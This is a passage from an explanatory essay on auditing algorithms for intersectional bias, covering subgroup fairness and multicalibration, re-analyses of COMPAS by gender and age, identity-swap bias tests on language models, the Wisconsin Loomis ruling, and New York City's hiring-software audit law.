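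In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a more extreme version, in which a tool flags every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. They named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can be deliberate or accidental, as when a developer equalises rates by race and by gender without checking the combinations. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that several standard methods for making predictions fairer often pass the test for each attribute but leave substantial gaps between subgroups.

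A single-attribute audit can also detect a gap but understate it. The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men. When they also split the photographs by skin tone, its error rates were 34.7% for darker-skinned women, 12.0% for darker-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The overall rate for women therefore combined two very different rates. The figures are for 2017 products, but the study made the combined breakdown a familiar part of software audits.

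### Subgroup fairness

An auditor who wants to check every combination needs a rule for how much of a gap to tolerate, and in how large a group. For false positives, Kearns and colleagues define subgroup fairness with two quantities for each group *g*:

- α is the share of the whole population who belong to *g* and do not have the outcome.
- β is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate.

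A tool is fair to a chosen collection of groups if, for every group in it:

α × β ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor sets. In the example of the four groups, suppose the population also includes 400 people who do reoffend, which makes 800 in all. Each group of 100 then has an α of 0.125 and a β of 0.20, so the product is 0.025. A tolerance of 0.02 would catch the problem. For race alone β is zero, and the tool passes at any tolerance.

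Multiplying by group size keeps a tool from failing the test because of chance gaps among a handful of people, but it also lets a tool pass while treating a small group very badly. Suppose another group in the same population has only eight non-reoffenders, 1% of the total, and the tool flags all eight. If the overall rate is 30%, the gap is 0.70 and the product is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, well under the limit. Crenshaw's plaintiffs belonged to groups of this kind. An auditor who wants to detect bias against such groups has to set a lower tolerance and collect more data.

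The other difficulty is the number of groups. With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are 2^*d* groups to check, or 262,144 for 18 attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching such a collection for an unfairly treated group is equivalent to predicting the tool's decisions from the protected attributes, a standard problem in machine learning. In the extreme example, neither race nor gender alone predicts who gets flagged better than a coin toss, but the rule "Black man or white woman" predicts it perfectly. That rule also describes the unequal treatment, so finding it is the same as finding the unfairly treated group.

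In theory, this equivalence makes auditing hard, because no efficient method solves the prediction problem on every dataset. In practice, ordinary learning methods often solve it well enough. Kearns and colleagues used them to train a classifier through a game between two players. A "learner" proposes a classifier, an "auditor" finds the group that it treats most unequally, and the learner adjusts. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the result had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups and still made useful predictions. However, the method produces a random mixture of classifiers, so a person's result can depend on chance.

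### Multicalibration

Subgroup fairness extends ProPublica's measure to many groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) does the same for calibration, which is closer to Northpointe's measure. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated in each of them, even when the groups overlap.

A lender can use calibrated scores and still treat people badly. Suppose that in a poor neighbourhood 50 applicants each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and 50 have a 30% chance. A bank that gives all 100 a score of 60% is calibrated for the neighbourhood, because 60 of them are expected to repay. But if it lends only to applicants who score above 70%, it rejects all 50 who are likely to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if the data include something that distinguishes the two halves, such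 as steady employment, and the collection of groups that must be calibrated includes those defined by it.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer this approach to equal error rates, and use a weather forecast to explain why. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, as forecast. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than B's, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. The argument resembles Hedden's coin example and is open to the same objection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they address only the bias that enters when a program learns from data, not bias in the data themselves. A score that is multicalibrated to arrests would still reproduce any bias in policing.

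Multicalibration has a practical advantage over equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can adjust any existing predictor to be multicalibrated without making it less accurate, as measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. Their simplest bound on the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. They describe methods with tighter bounds, but any method needs enough people in each group.

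### Small groups and many tests

ProPublica's two-year file contains 7,214 people, of whom 637 are Hispanic, 32 Asian and 18 Native American. Splitting those groups by sex and age soon leaves too few people to estimate error rates reliably. If a tool's true false positive rate is 30%, the rate in a sample of 400 non-reoffenders will usually fall within 4.5 points of that. In a sample of 25, it could easily fall anywhere from 12% to 48%.

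Checking many groups raises the risk of finding gaps that are not there. An auditor who tests 48 groups at the usual 5% level should expect two or three to look biased by chance, even if the tool treats all of them alike. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 91%. Kearns and colleagues add that any imperfect tool looks unfair to a "group" made up of the people it got wrong, so the auditor has to limit which groups to test before looking at the errors.

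*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents two procedures that allow for this. Both redraw the records at random many times to estimate how much each group's result could vary.

1. **Certifying** means declaring that a group's gap is within some limit. The procedure keeps the chance that even one such declaration is wrong below a set level, because a false all-clear could leave people exposed to harm.
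2. **Flagging** means listing groups whose gap exceeds a limit. Here the procedure controls the average share of false flags on the list, for example at 10%. A false flag costs only a second look.

The procedure first computes a p-value for each group, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were within the limit. It then flags the longest list of groups whose p-values are all small enough for the length of the list. With 48 groups and a 10% limit on false flags, a list of one needs a p-value below about 0.002, and a list of ten needs all ten below about 0.021. A group that the procedure doesn't flag may still have a large gap but too few members for the procedure to detect it.

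### COMPAS and women

Gender on its own already gives a result that the argument about race obscured. The counts in ProPublica's two-year file are as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,395 | 5,819 |
| Base rate | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| False positive rate | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| False negative rate | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 51.3% | 63.5% |

The pattern for gender is the reverse of the pattern for race. Error rates are almost the same for women and men, so COMPAS is fair to both by ProPublica's measure. Predictive values differ by 12 points, three times the gap between Black and white defendants, so COMPAS is unfair to women by the measure Northpointe used to defend it. Because women and men have different base rates, Chouldechova's equation implies that nearly equal error rates must produce unequal predictive values.

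Larson and colleagues noticed the problem and estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. These figures come from their survival analysis, which avoids the selection mistake in the two-year file. In the regression, a woman who otherwise matched the reference group was 19% more likely than a man in that group to get a higher-risk label. These findings appeared in the account of methods, but *Machine Bias*, the article that most people read, left them out.

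Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, found that women had a lower rate of new arrest than men at every level of predicted risk, not only the highest, and concluded that COMPAS is unfair to women. In two 2019 articles, the law professor Melissa Hamilton examined groups that the public debate had mostly ignored. *The Sexist Algorithm* found that COMPAS put women in higher risk groups than their later arrests justified. *The Biased Algorithm* reported evidence of a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, meaning that a rule that never mentions ethnicity still has worse results for them.

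As with race, the comparison depends on arrests. Downey, in *Fairness by Gender*, assumes for the sake of argument that the recorded rates are accurate. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offence, the true gap is smaller than the recorded one.

A likely cause is the default norm group, which ranks women only against other women. Since women reoffend less than men on average, the same score would mean a lower risk for a woman. If Broward kept the default, it could largely fix the problem by ranking everyone on one scale, which would lower women's scores. Their false positive rate would then fall below men's, and the tool would miss more of the women who do reoffend. In the *Loomis* case, the courts considered whether a risk tool may use gender as an input at all.

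### COMPAS with attributes combined

Cherian and Candès applied their flagging procedure to 6,781 defendants from ProPublica's data. They formed 48 groups from race, sex and age (58 according to their paper's introduction) and looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five points above the overall average, with a 10% limit on false flags.

The procedure traced the high false positive rate among Black defendants mainly to the younger ones. It also flagged nearly every group of people under 25, whatever their race or sex. This fits Rudin and colleagues' finding that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. The racial gap remains in the combined audit, but youth appears to be a large part of the explanation.

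They then repeated the search for predictive value, looking for groups at least five points below average. The search flagged women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the flags alone do not show whether the problem affects women generally or comes mostly from white women under 25. The search did not flag Black women as a group, perhaps because their predictive value is closer to average or because the evidence was weaker.

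For race alone, the certifying procedure supported Northpointe. With 90% confidence, a higher-risk label was right at least 1.87 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Cherian and Candès also compared each subgroup of Black defendants with all white defendants, and the company's claim of equal predictive value held for several subgroups but not all. Young men of any race tended to have higher predictive values.

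Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, did not list the groups in advance. Their method, Conditional Bias Scan, searches for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias:

1. The auditor picks a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a measure, such as the false positive rate.
2. For each person in the class, the program estimates what the tool would do with someone outside the class who is similar in every other recorded way.
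3. The program searches the combinations of the remaining attributes for the subgroup whose actual results differ most from those estimates.
4. It repeats the search on reshuffled data, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce when so many combinations are in play.

For false positive rates the scan picked out Black men.

| False positive rate | Black | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
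| Men only | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
| Both sexes | 42% | 20% | 22 points |

The two rows are close, so this result mostly reflects a gap that ProPublica had already found. Black men have a higher rate than Black defendants overall, so Black women must have a lower one, and by the same reasoning the rate for other women must be slightly above 20%. The racial gap in false positives was therefore narrower among women than among men. The scans based on predictive value found no significant bias against Black defendants or any subgroup of them.

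Defendants under 25 were arrested again more often than older ones (56% against 46%), and COMPAS scores were about equally well calibrated for both age groups. But among men with no more than five past offences, older men were arrested again less often than younger men with similar scores, and higher-risk labels were wrong more often for the older men. An audit by age alone would not have shown this bias. Boxer and colleagues call it "contextual" because it depends on a defendant's record as well as on protected attributes.

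The scan also found a high false positive rate among people under 25 charged with felonies, but that finding deserves less weight. When Boxer and colleagues simulated a subgroup with a higher base rate and well-calibrated predictions, the scans for error rates flagged bias and those for predictive value did not. The high false positive rate among young defendants may therefore reflect how often they are arrested again. The known conflict between error rates and predictive value can arise within a subgroup too.

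Combining attributes leaves ProPublica's main finding largely unchanged but shows that the disparity is concentrated among young people and men. It weakens Northpointe's reply more, because predictive parity roughly held between Black and white defendants but failed for women and for older men with short records, two groups that received little attention in the public debate.

### Adding identities to the coreference test

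Winogender doesn't measure bias by race, age or class, because its sentences mention only an occupation. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, added such details to the WinoBias sentences, in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers. Their test set, WinoIdentity, puts a word such as "young", "poor" or "Muslim" before an occupation, so "the nurse" becomes "the young nurse". It has 25 of these markers, covering ten attributes, and uses each with both "she" and "he" to make 50 combined identities.

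The set has 245,700 prompts, made by combining 1,575 sentences with 2 pronouns, 26 versions (25 with a marker and one without) and 3 placements. The marker goes before the worker the pronoun refers to, before the other worker, or before both, in which case the two get contrasting words such as "young" and "old".

Each prompt ends by stating that the pronoun refers to "the", and the model has to supply the next word. Khan and colleagues measure its confidence as:

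confidence = P(correct occupation) − P(other occupation)

A score of 1 means the model is certain and right, 0 means it cannot choose, and −1 means it is certain and wrong. For each attribute, the researchers average the confidence scores for each identity and subtract the lowest average from the highest. For age, the identities are young women, old women, young men and old men.

They tested five open models, all released in 2023 or 2024 and much weaker than current ones. The table gives the gaps for three of them when the marker is on the correct worker. As in WinoBias, Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world, while Type 2 sentences require only grammar.

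| Gap in confidence | Llama 3, Type 1 | Llama 3, Type 2 | Mistral, Type 1 | Mistral, Type 2 | Pythia, Type 1 | Pythia, Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker ("she" against "he") | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.178 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| Religion | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Age | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Race | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.122 |
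| Body type | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Rich or poor | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.134 |

The largest gap, 0.40, is between rich and poor identities in Mistral, which has gaps above 0.20 on seven of the ten attributes. Pythia appears the fairest only because it can hardly do the task. Its average confidence without any marker was about 0.04 on Type 1 sentences, which left little room for differences between identities. SuperGLUE's parity score had the same weakness.

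These gaps are not all evidence of intersectional bias in Crenshaw's sense. A model that is less confident about anyone described as poor, regardless of gender, is biased by class alone, but the largest-minus-smallest measure would still show a gap. To show an interaction, an audit would need to find that "poor" lowers confidence more for "she" than for "he". The measure also tends to grow with the number of identities compared, but this cannot explain the main pattern, because class has only four identities, while religion has six and some of the smallest gaps.

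When the correct answer was "mechanic", Mistral's average confidence for "she" was −0.065, so it leaned slightly towards the wrong worker. Adding "transgender" lowered the average to −0.11, and adding "gay" instead lowered it to −0.24. Khan and colleagues call such cases double disadvantage, because the model already handles the identity badly and the occupation also goes against the stereotype.

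Most surprisingly, confidence also fell with markers such as "White", "cisgender" and "heterosexual", which writers usually leave unstated. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised sentences of this kind and could not reason about a slightly altered one. They rule out the extra word alone as the cause, because a marker on the other worker made little difference in Type 2 sentences.

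The drop in measured confidence may have a simpler explanation. When the sentence contains "the White nurse", a natural way to finish "the pronoun refers to the" is "White nurse". Some of the probability would then move from "nurse" to "White", and confidence would drop even if the model resolved the pronoun correctly. That would also explain why the drop depends on where the marker goes. It would not explain the results for "mechanic". Spreading probability over more words should push a score towards zero, but these scores were already below zero and fell further. The evidence that models treat some identities worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely on memory.

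Khan and colleagues also asked Mistral to reason step by step before answering. The gaps narrowed for some attributes, but overall confidence fell.

### Errors that appear only in combination

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) counted the biases that combined tests find and single-attribute tests miss. It covered 18 models, from BERT to GPT-3.5, using film reviews and four collections of legal documents. The program swaps words connected with race, gender or body type in real texts and checks whether the model's answer changes. It makes each swap separately and then two together. A bias is "hidden" if neither swap changes the answer alone but both together do.

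GPT-3.5 was asked whether the opinion in a film review was positive or negative. It answered "negative" for the original, which mentions "people" and "British moviegoers". The answer stayed the same when only "British" was changed to "Pakistani" or only "people" was changed to "trans women", but it became "positive" when both were changed.

Across all the models, two swaps changed the answer in 14.61% of texts, compared with 9.33% for single swaps. Of the changes from two swaps, 16.62% were hidden. Part of the difference between the two rates may be unrelated to identity, since two swaps alter more of the text than one and any edit can change a borderline answer. Some swaps also change the meaning. In another review, the program replaced "cute" with "manly" in a description of a film. The word describes the film rather than a person, so the model has reason to respond to the change.

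To keep the altered texts sensible, the program discards any whose grammatical structure no longer matches the original. This check removed 97.58% of them. On the 16 models trained for legal tasks, the discarded texts would have produced about ten times as many apparent errors as the valid ones. Without such a check, most of the apparent errors in a combined test would therefore come from malformed sentences.

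Single-attribute tests missed 17.0% of the errors that combined tests found (57,160 of 336,348), and combined tests missed 16.6% of the errors that single-attribute tests found (11,705 of 70,630). Souani and colleagues emphasise that the first count is much larger than the second, but this is mainly because combined tests found nearly five times as many errors. An auditor who replaced single-attribute tests with combined ones would find new errors but miss some that the single-attribute tests would have found.

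## The audits in courts, law and public policy

Seven weeks after ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited it in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which decided whether judges may use COMPAS at sentencing. The ruling is the clearest documented effect of either audit on the law. New York City has since required audits of hiring software to examine sex and race in combination, but it took its measure of fairness from employment law.

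### The case of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, under an agreement that let the judge take the other charges into account.

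The report the judge received before sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated Loomis high on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision. The maximum was 17 and a half years.

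Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, because its formula was secret, it relied on data about groups, and it took gender into account.

Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) to challenge the secrecy of COMPAS. In that case, a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence never saw. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin court, thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, so he could check the answers and argue that the scores were wrong.

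This answers only part of the objection. A defendant who checks the list can catch a clerk's mistake, but he can't find out how much the 12 arrests counted towards his score or whether they should have counted less. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The evidence on accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers for California's prison system declined to recommend COMPAS for individuals, but a 2010 study there found the general scale met the usual standard, while the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not finished any test on its own population. The justices said they could not judge the science.

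Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court had made this ignorance worse. Her colleagues had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining COMPAS, although neither side's lawyers could say much about how it worked. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She also cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS.

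The court accepted that a score describes a group of people who resemble the defendant. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections acknowledges that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. The justices concluded that a score would raise a constitutional problem if it determined the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it with other factors.

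### Gender and accuracy

Because the formula was secret, the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The State said it assessed men and women alike and then ranked each person against others of the same gender. The court did not settle the question. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both, and that including gender served defendants as well as the courts if it made the scores more accurate. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

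The court's reasoning fits a tool that counts gender as a risk factor, which would lower women's scores. Ranking each sex separately raises them. Suppose a woman's raw score is higher than those of 72% of women but only 55% of men. She gets an 8, which is in the high band, when ranked against women, but would get a 6 if ranked against men. In Broward County, a higher-risk label was correct less often for women than for men, as one would expect from separate rankings. If the State described COMPAS correctly, the ranking probably helped Loomis, since adding women to his comparison group would have raised his score.

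The court supported its view with a 2015 article by Melissa Hamilton, who had written that ignoring gender when predicting reoffending is itself unjust. In *The Sexist Algorithm* (2019), she found that COMPAS overestimated women's risk.

Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, objects to treating accuracy as sufficient. Her example is *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a US Supreme Court case about the armed forces' use of sex as a stand-in for having a financially dependent spouse. It was an accurate stand-in, because far more men than women had dependent spouses. But this was so because women had been kept out of work, and a benefit rule built on that fact would add to the harm. Hellman therefore asks judges two questions:

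1. Did past injustice plausibly cause the link between sex and the trait that the tool predicts?
2. Would using sex in this particular way compound that injustice?

For risk scores, she is unsure about the first question, because the evidence linking testosterone to violence is conflicting and she doubts that every difference in how boys and girls grow up is unjust. If the answer is yes, the answer to the second question depends on how the score uses sex. Using sex to predict reoffending tends to help women, and she would presumptively allow it. Ranking women only against women makes them look riskier, so it is more likely to compound injustice and could be impermissible.

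Hellman's test has the advantage of addressing how a tool uses sex, which the Wisconsin court left unresolved. Its weakness is that judges would have to decide why men commit more crime than women, which is harder than deciding whether a variable improves a prediction.

Loomis argued only due process, but he cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a case about equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified unequal treatment. In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drink-driving, and the justices thought 2% too weak a basis for treating all young men differently. In a review of Hellman's article for the legal journal Jotwell, Christopher Slobogin writes that Loomis might well have won on equal protection. Slobogin assumes that removing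 sex from COMPAS would harm women, which does not fit Hellman's account of separate rankings.

### What judges must read

The Wisconsin court let judges consider COMPAS scores but barred them from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether it is safe to supervise an offender in the community, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and include five warnings:

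- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
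- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

ProPublica had a limited influence on the third warning. The justices reported its finding that Black defendants in Broward were far more likely to be wrongly judged higher risk, noted that Northpointe disputed it, and said that this study and others raised concerns. But they had already cited a 2015 law review article for the concern that such tools rate minorities as higher risk, and the warning follows that wording. It does not mention wrong predictions, which were ProPublica's main concern. Northpointe could accept the warning, since it agreed that COMPAS rated more Black defendants as higher risk.

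The court also cited *Machine Bias* to support the claim that COMPAS predicts better for white offenders than for Black ones, but ProPublica had found almost identical concordance for the two groups.

The limits are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use low scores to keep people out of prison, but a judge who does this and doesn't do the same for similar people with high scores is using the score to help decide who goes to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to make the rule clearer in a separate opinion, where she wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

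In Loomis's case, the court accepted the judge's later statement that he would have given the same sentence without the scores. Such statements are weak evidence, because people are bad at knowing what influenced them. Court records are better evidence, and Bahl, Topaz and colleagues found in Broward's records that confinement rose with the scores. The five warnings contain no figures, such as how many people rated high risk are arrested again, so a judge who reads them cannot tell how far to discount a score.

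### Risk scores after Loomis

Northpointe's successor company, equivant, announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the ruling allowed the state to continue using COMPAS to help judges with sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012.

Loomis appealed to the US Supreme Court. The federal government urged the justices not to take the case, partly because only one other state's highest court had addressed the issue and the Wisconsin court had not established how COMPAS used gender. The Court declined to hear it in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place but set no national rule.

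Risk scoring continued to spread despite ProPublica's audit. Some states, including Kentucky, already required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing. In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress ordered that a tool be developed to help determine which federal prisoners can leave prison early.

ProPublica's findings would also be hard to turn into a constitutional claim. Under *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a rule that never mentions sex can stand even if it severely disadvantages women, unless the state adopted it for that purpose. The Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, although few women had been able to become veterans. By the same reasoning, a Black defendant bringing an equal protection claim would have to prove not only that COMPAS wrongly flags Black people more often than white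 people, but that officials chose it because of that effect. Hellman recognises that this doctrine conflicts with her principle and thinks it should change.

In a second article, Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. She treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. The Broward counts give these ratios:

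| | False positives for each false negative |
|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.5 |
| White defendants | 0.8 |
| Women | 1.5 |
| Men | 1.0 |

By this measure, COMPAS looks suspect for women as well as for Black defendants, even though its error rates are nearly the same for women and men. The ratio also depends on base rates, which is one reason to treat it as a prompt to investigate further.

Hellman also argues that developers wrongly assume the law forbids any use of race, which discourages them from making tools fairer and more accurate. This matters because equalising error rates usually means treating scores differently by race. Slobogin, however, thinks the Supreme Court's decision in *Buck v. Davis* (2017) probably bars using race as a risk factor.

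### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that employers use to screen people for hiring and promotion. The city's Public Advocate describes it in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the United States. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results.

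The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In this invented example, the tool selects 230 of 800 job applicants.

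| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 110 | 27.5% | 0.92 |
| White applicants | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 400 | 110 | 27.5% | 0.92 |
| White women | 200 | 70 | 35% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 70 | 35% | 1.00 |
| White men | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.71 |
| Black women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.57 |

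The ratio for Black women is 20 ÷ 35 = 0.57, although the ratios for women and for Black applicants are both 0.92, so an audit of gender or race alone would have missed the problem. The law therefore requires the comparison that the court refused to make in the General Motors case. However, the city's rules let an auditor exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.57 has complied. Auditors often compare results with the "four-fifths rule" from federal employment guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is so crude that it flags some practices needlessly and misses others. If an employer selects three of ten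 men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would bring it to 1. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 41%, the ratio is 0.82, which passes even though 900 fewer people are selected from one group.

An impact ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing how well applicants would have done the job, which employers never learn about those they reject. But it cannot distinguish a biased tool from a difference between groups of applicants. In ProPublica's data, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants received a low-risk label. If that label is treated as the favourable result, the ratio is 0.63. An auditor would see a disparity in this figure, but it would not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

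A hiring tool can also have a good overall ratio while treating applicants unequally across jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study finding that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. For example, if a tool favoured Black applicants for warehouse work and white applicants for management, an audit that pooled both jobs could produce a ratio of 1.

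### How the city has enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has been able to enforce the law since July 2023. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of work. The audit judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

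*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article from a technology vendor, reports that the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints in two years, and that operators correctly directed only three of the 12 test calls investigators made to the city's complaint line.

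The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. A rejected applicant sees one decision and has no way to calculate a selection rate, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss most violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list limited proactive enforcement, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the companies' audits among the Comptroller's main criticisms. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more reviews on its own initiative.

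The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list any automated hiring tools they use and to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official who became commissioner that year. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, along with pricing and subscription cancellations, which affect far more people than hiring software does.

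The city is less strict about its own software. According to City & State (2026), the Comptroller found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on governing its use of AI. City agencies report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. As a result, a private employer's hiring tool may be legally required to have a bias audit when a tool that a city agency uses on residents is not.

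### Other laws, and what the audits influenced

Most newer rules on AI at work concern notice or human involvement rather than a measure of fairness. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. A California bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in September, would stop employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers. Neither measure would reveal whether a tool rejects Black women more often than other applicants. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California regulators are also increasing their scrutiny of AI hiring tools.

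Federal policy has moved the other way. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, lets workers challenge a practice that disadvantages one group even if the employer did not intend it. According to Mills, federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing the law against unintentional disadvantage contradicts Title VII. An impact ratio is evidence that a practice disadvantages one group, so if federal agencies stop acting on it, enforcement will depend more on private lawsuits, states and cities. Two current cases test whether companies that sell hiring software are also liable. *Mobley v. Workday* involves discrimination claims, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns whether scoring applicants triggers the disclosure duties that apply to consumer reports.

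Local Law 144 resembles an intersectional version of ProPublica's audit, but the resemblance is not evidence that ProPublica influenced the law. The law's ratio compares selection rates, as federal employment guidelines had done since the 1970s, and does not measure false positives, which were central to ProPublica's case. The Wisconsin warnings do have a documented link to ProPublica, because the justices cited its work.

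There is no evidence that Winogender has influenced any law, regulation or court decision. It has influenced researchers and the tests that developers run. The law on hiring software deals with results for applicants rather than how a program interprets pronouns. If a résumé screener misread "she" in reference letters and credited a woman's achievements to her manager, a Local Law 144 audit might show a lower selection rate for women. Finding the cause would require a test with minimal pairs, which the law does not mandate.
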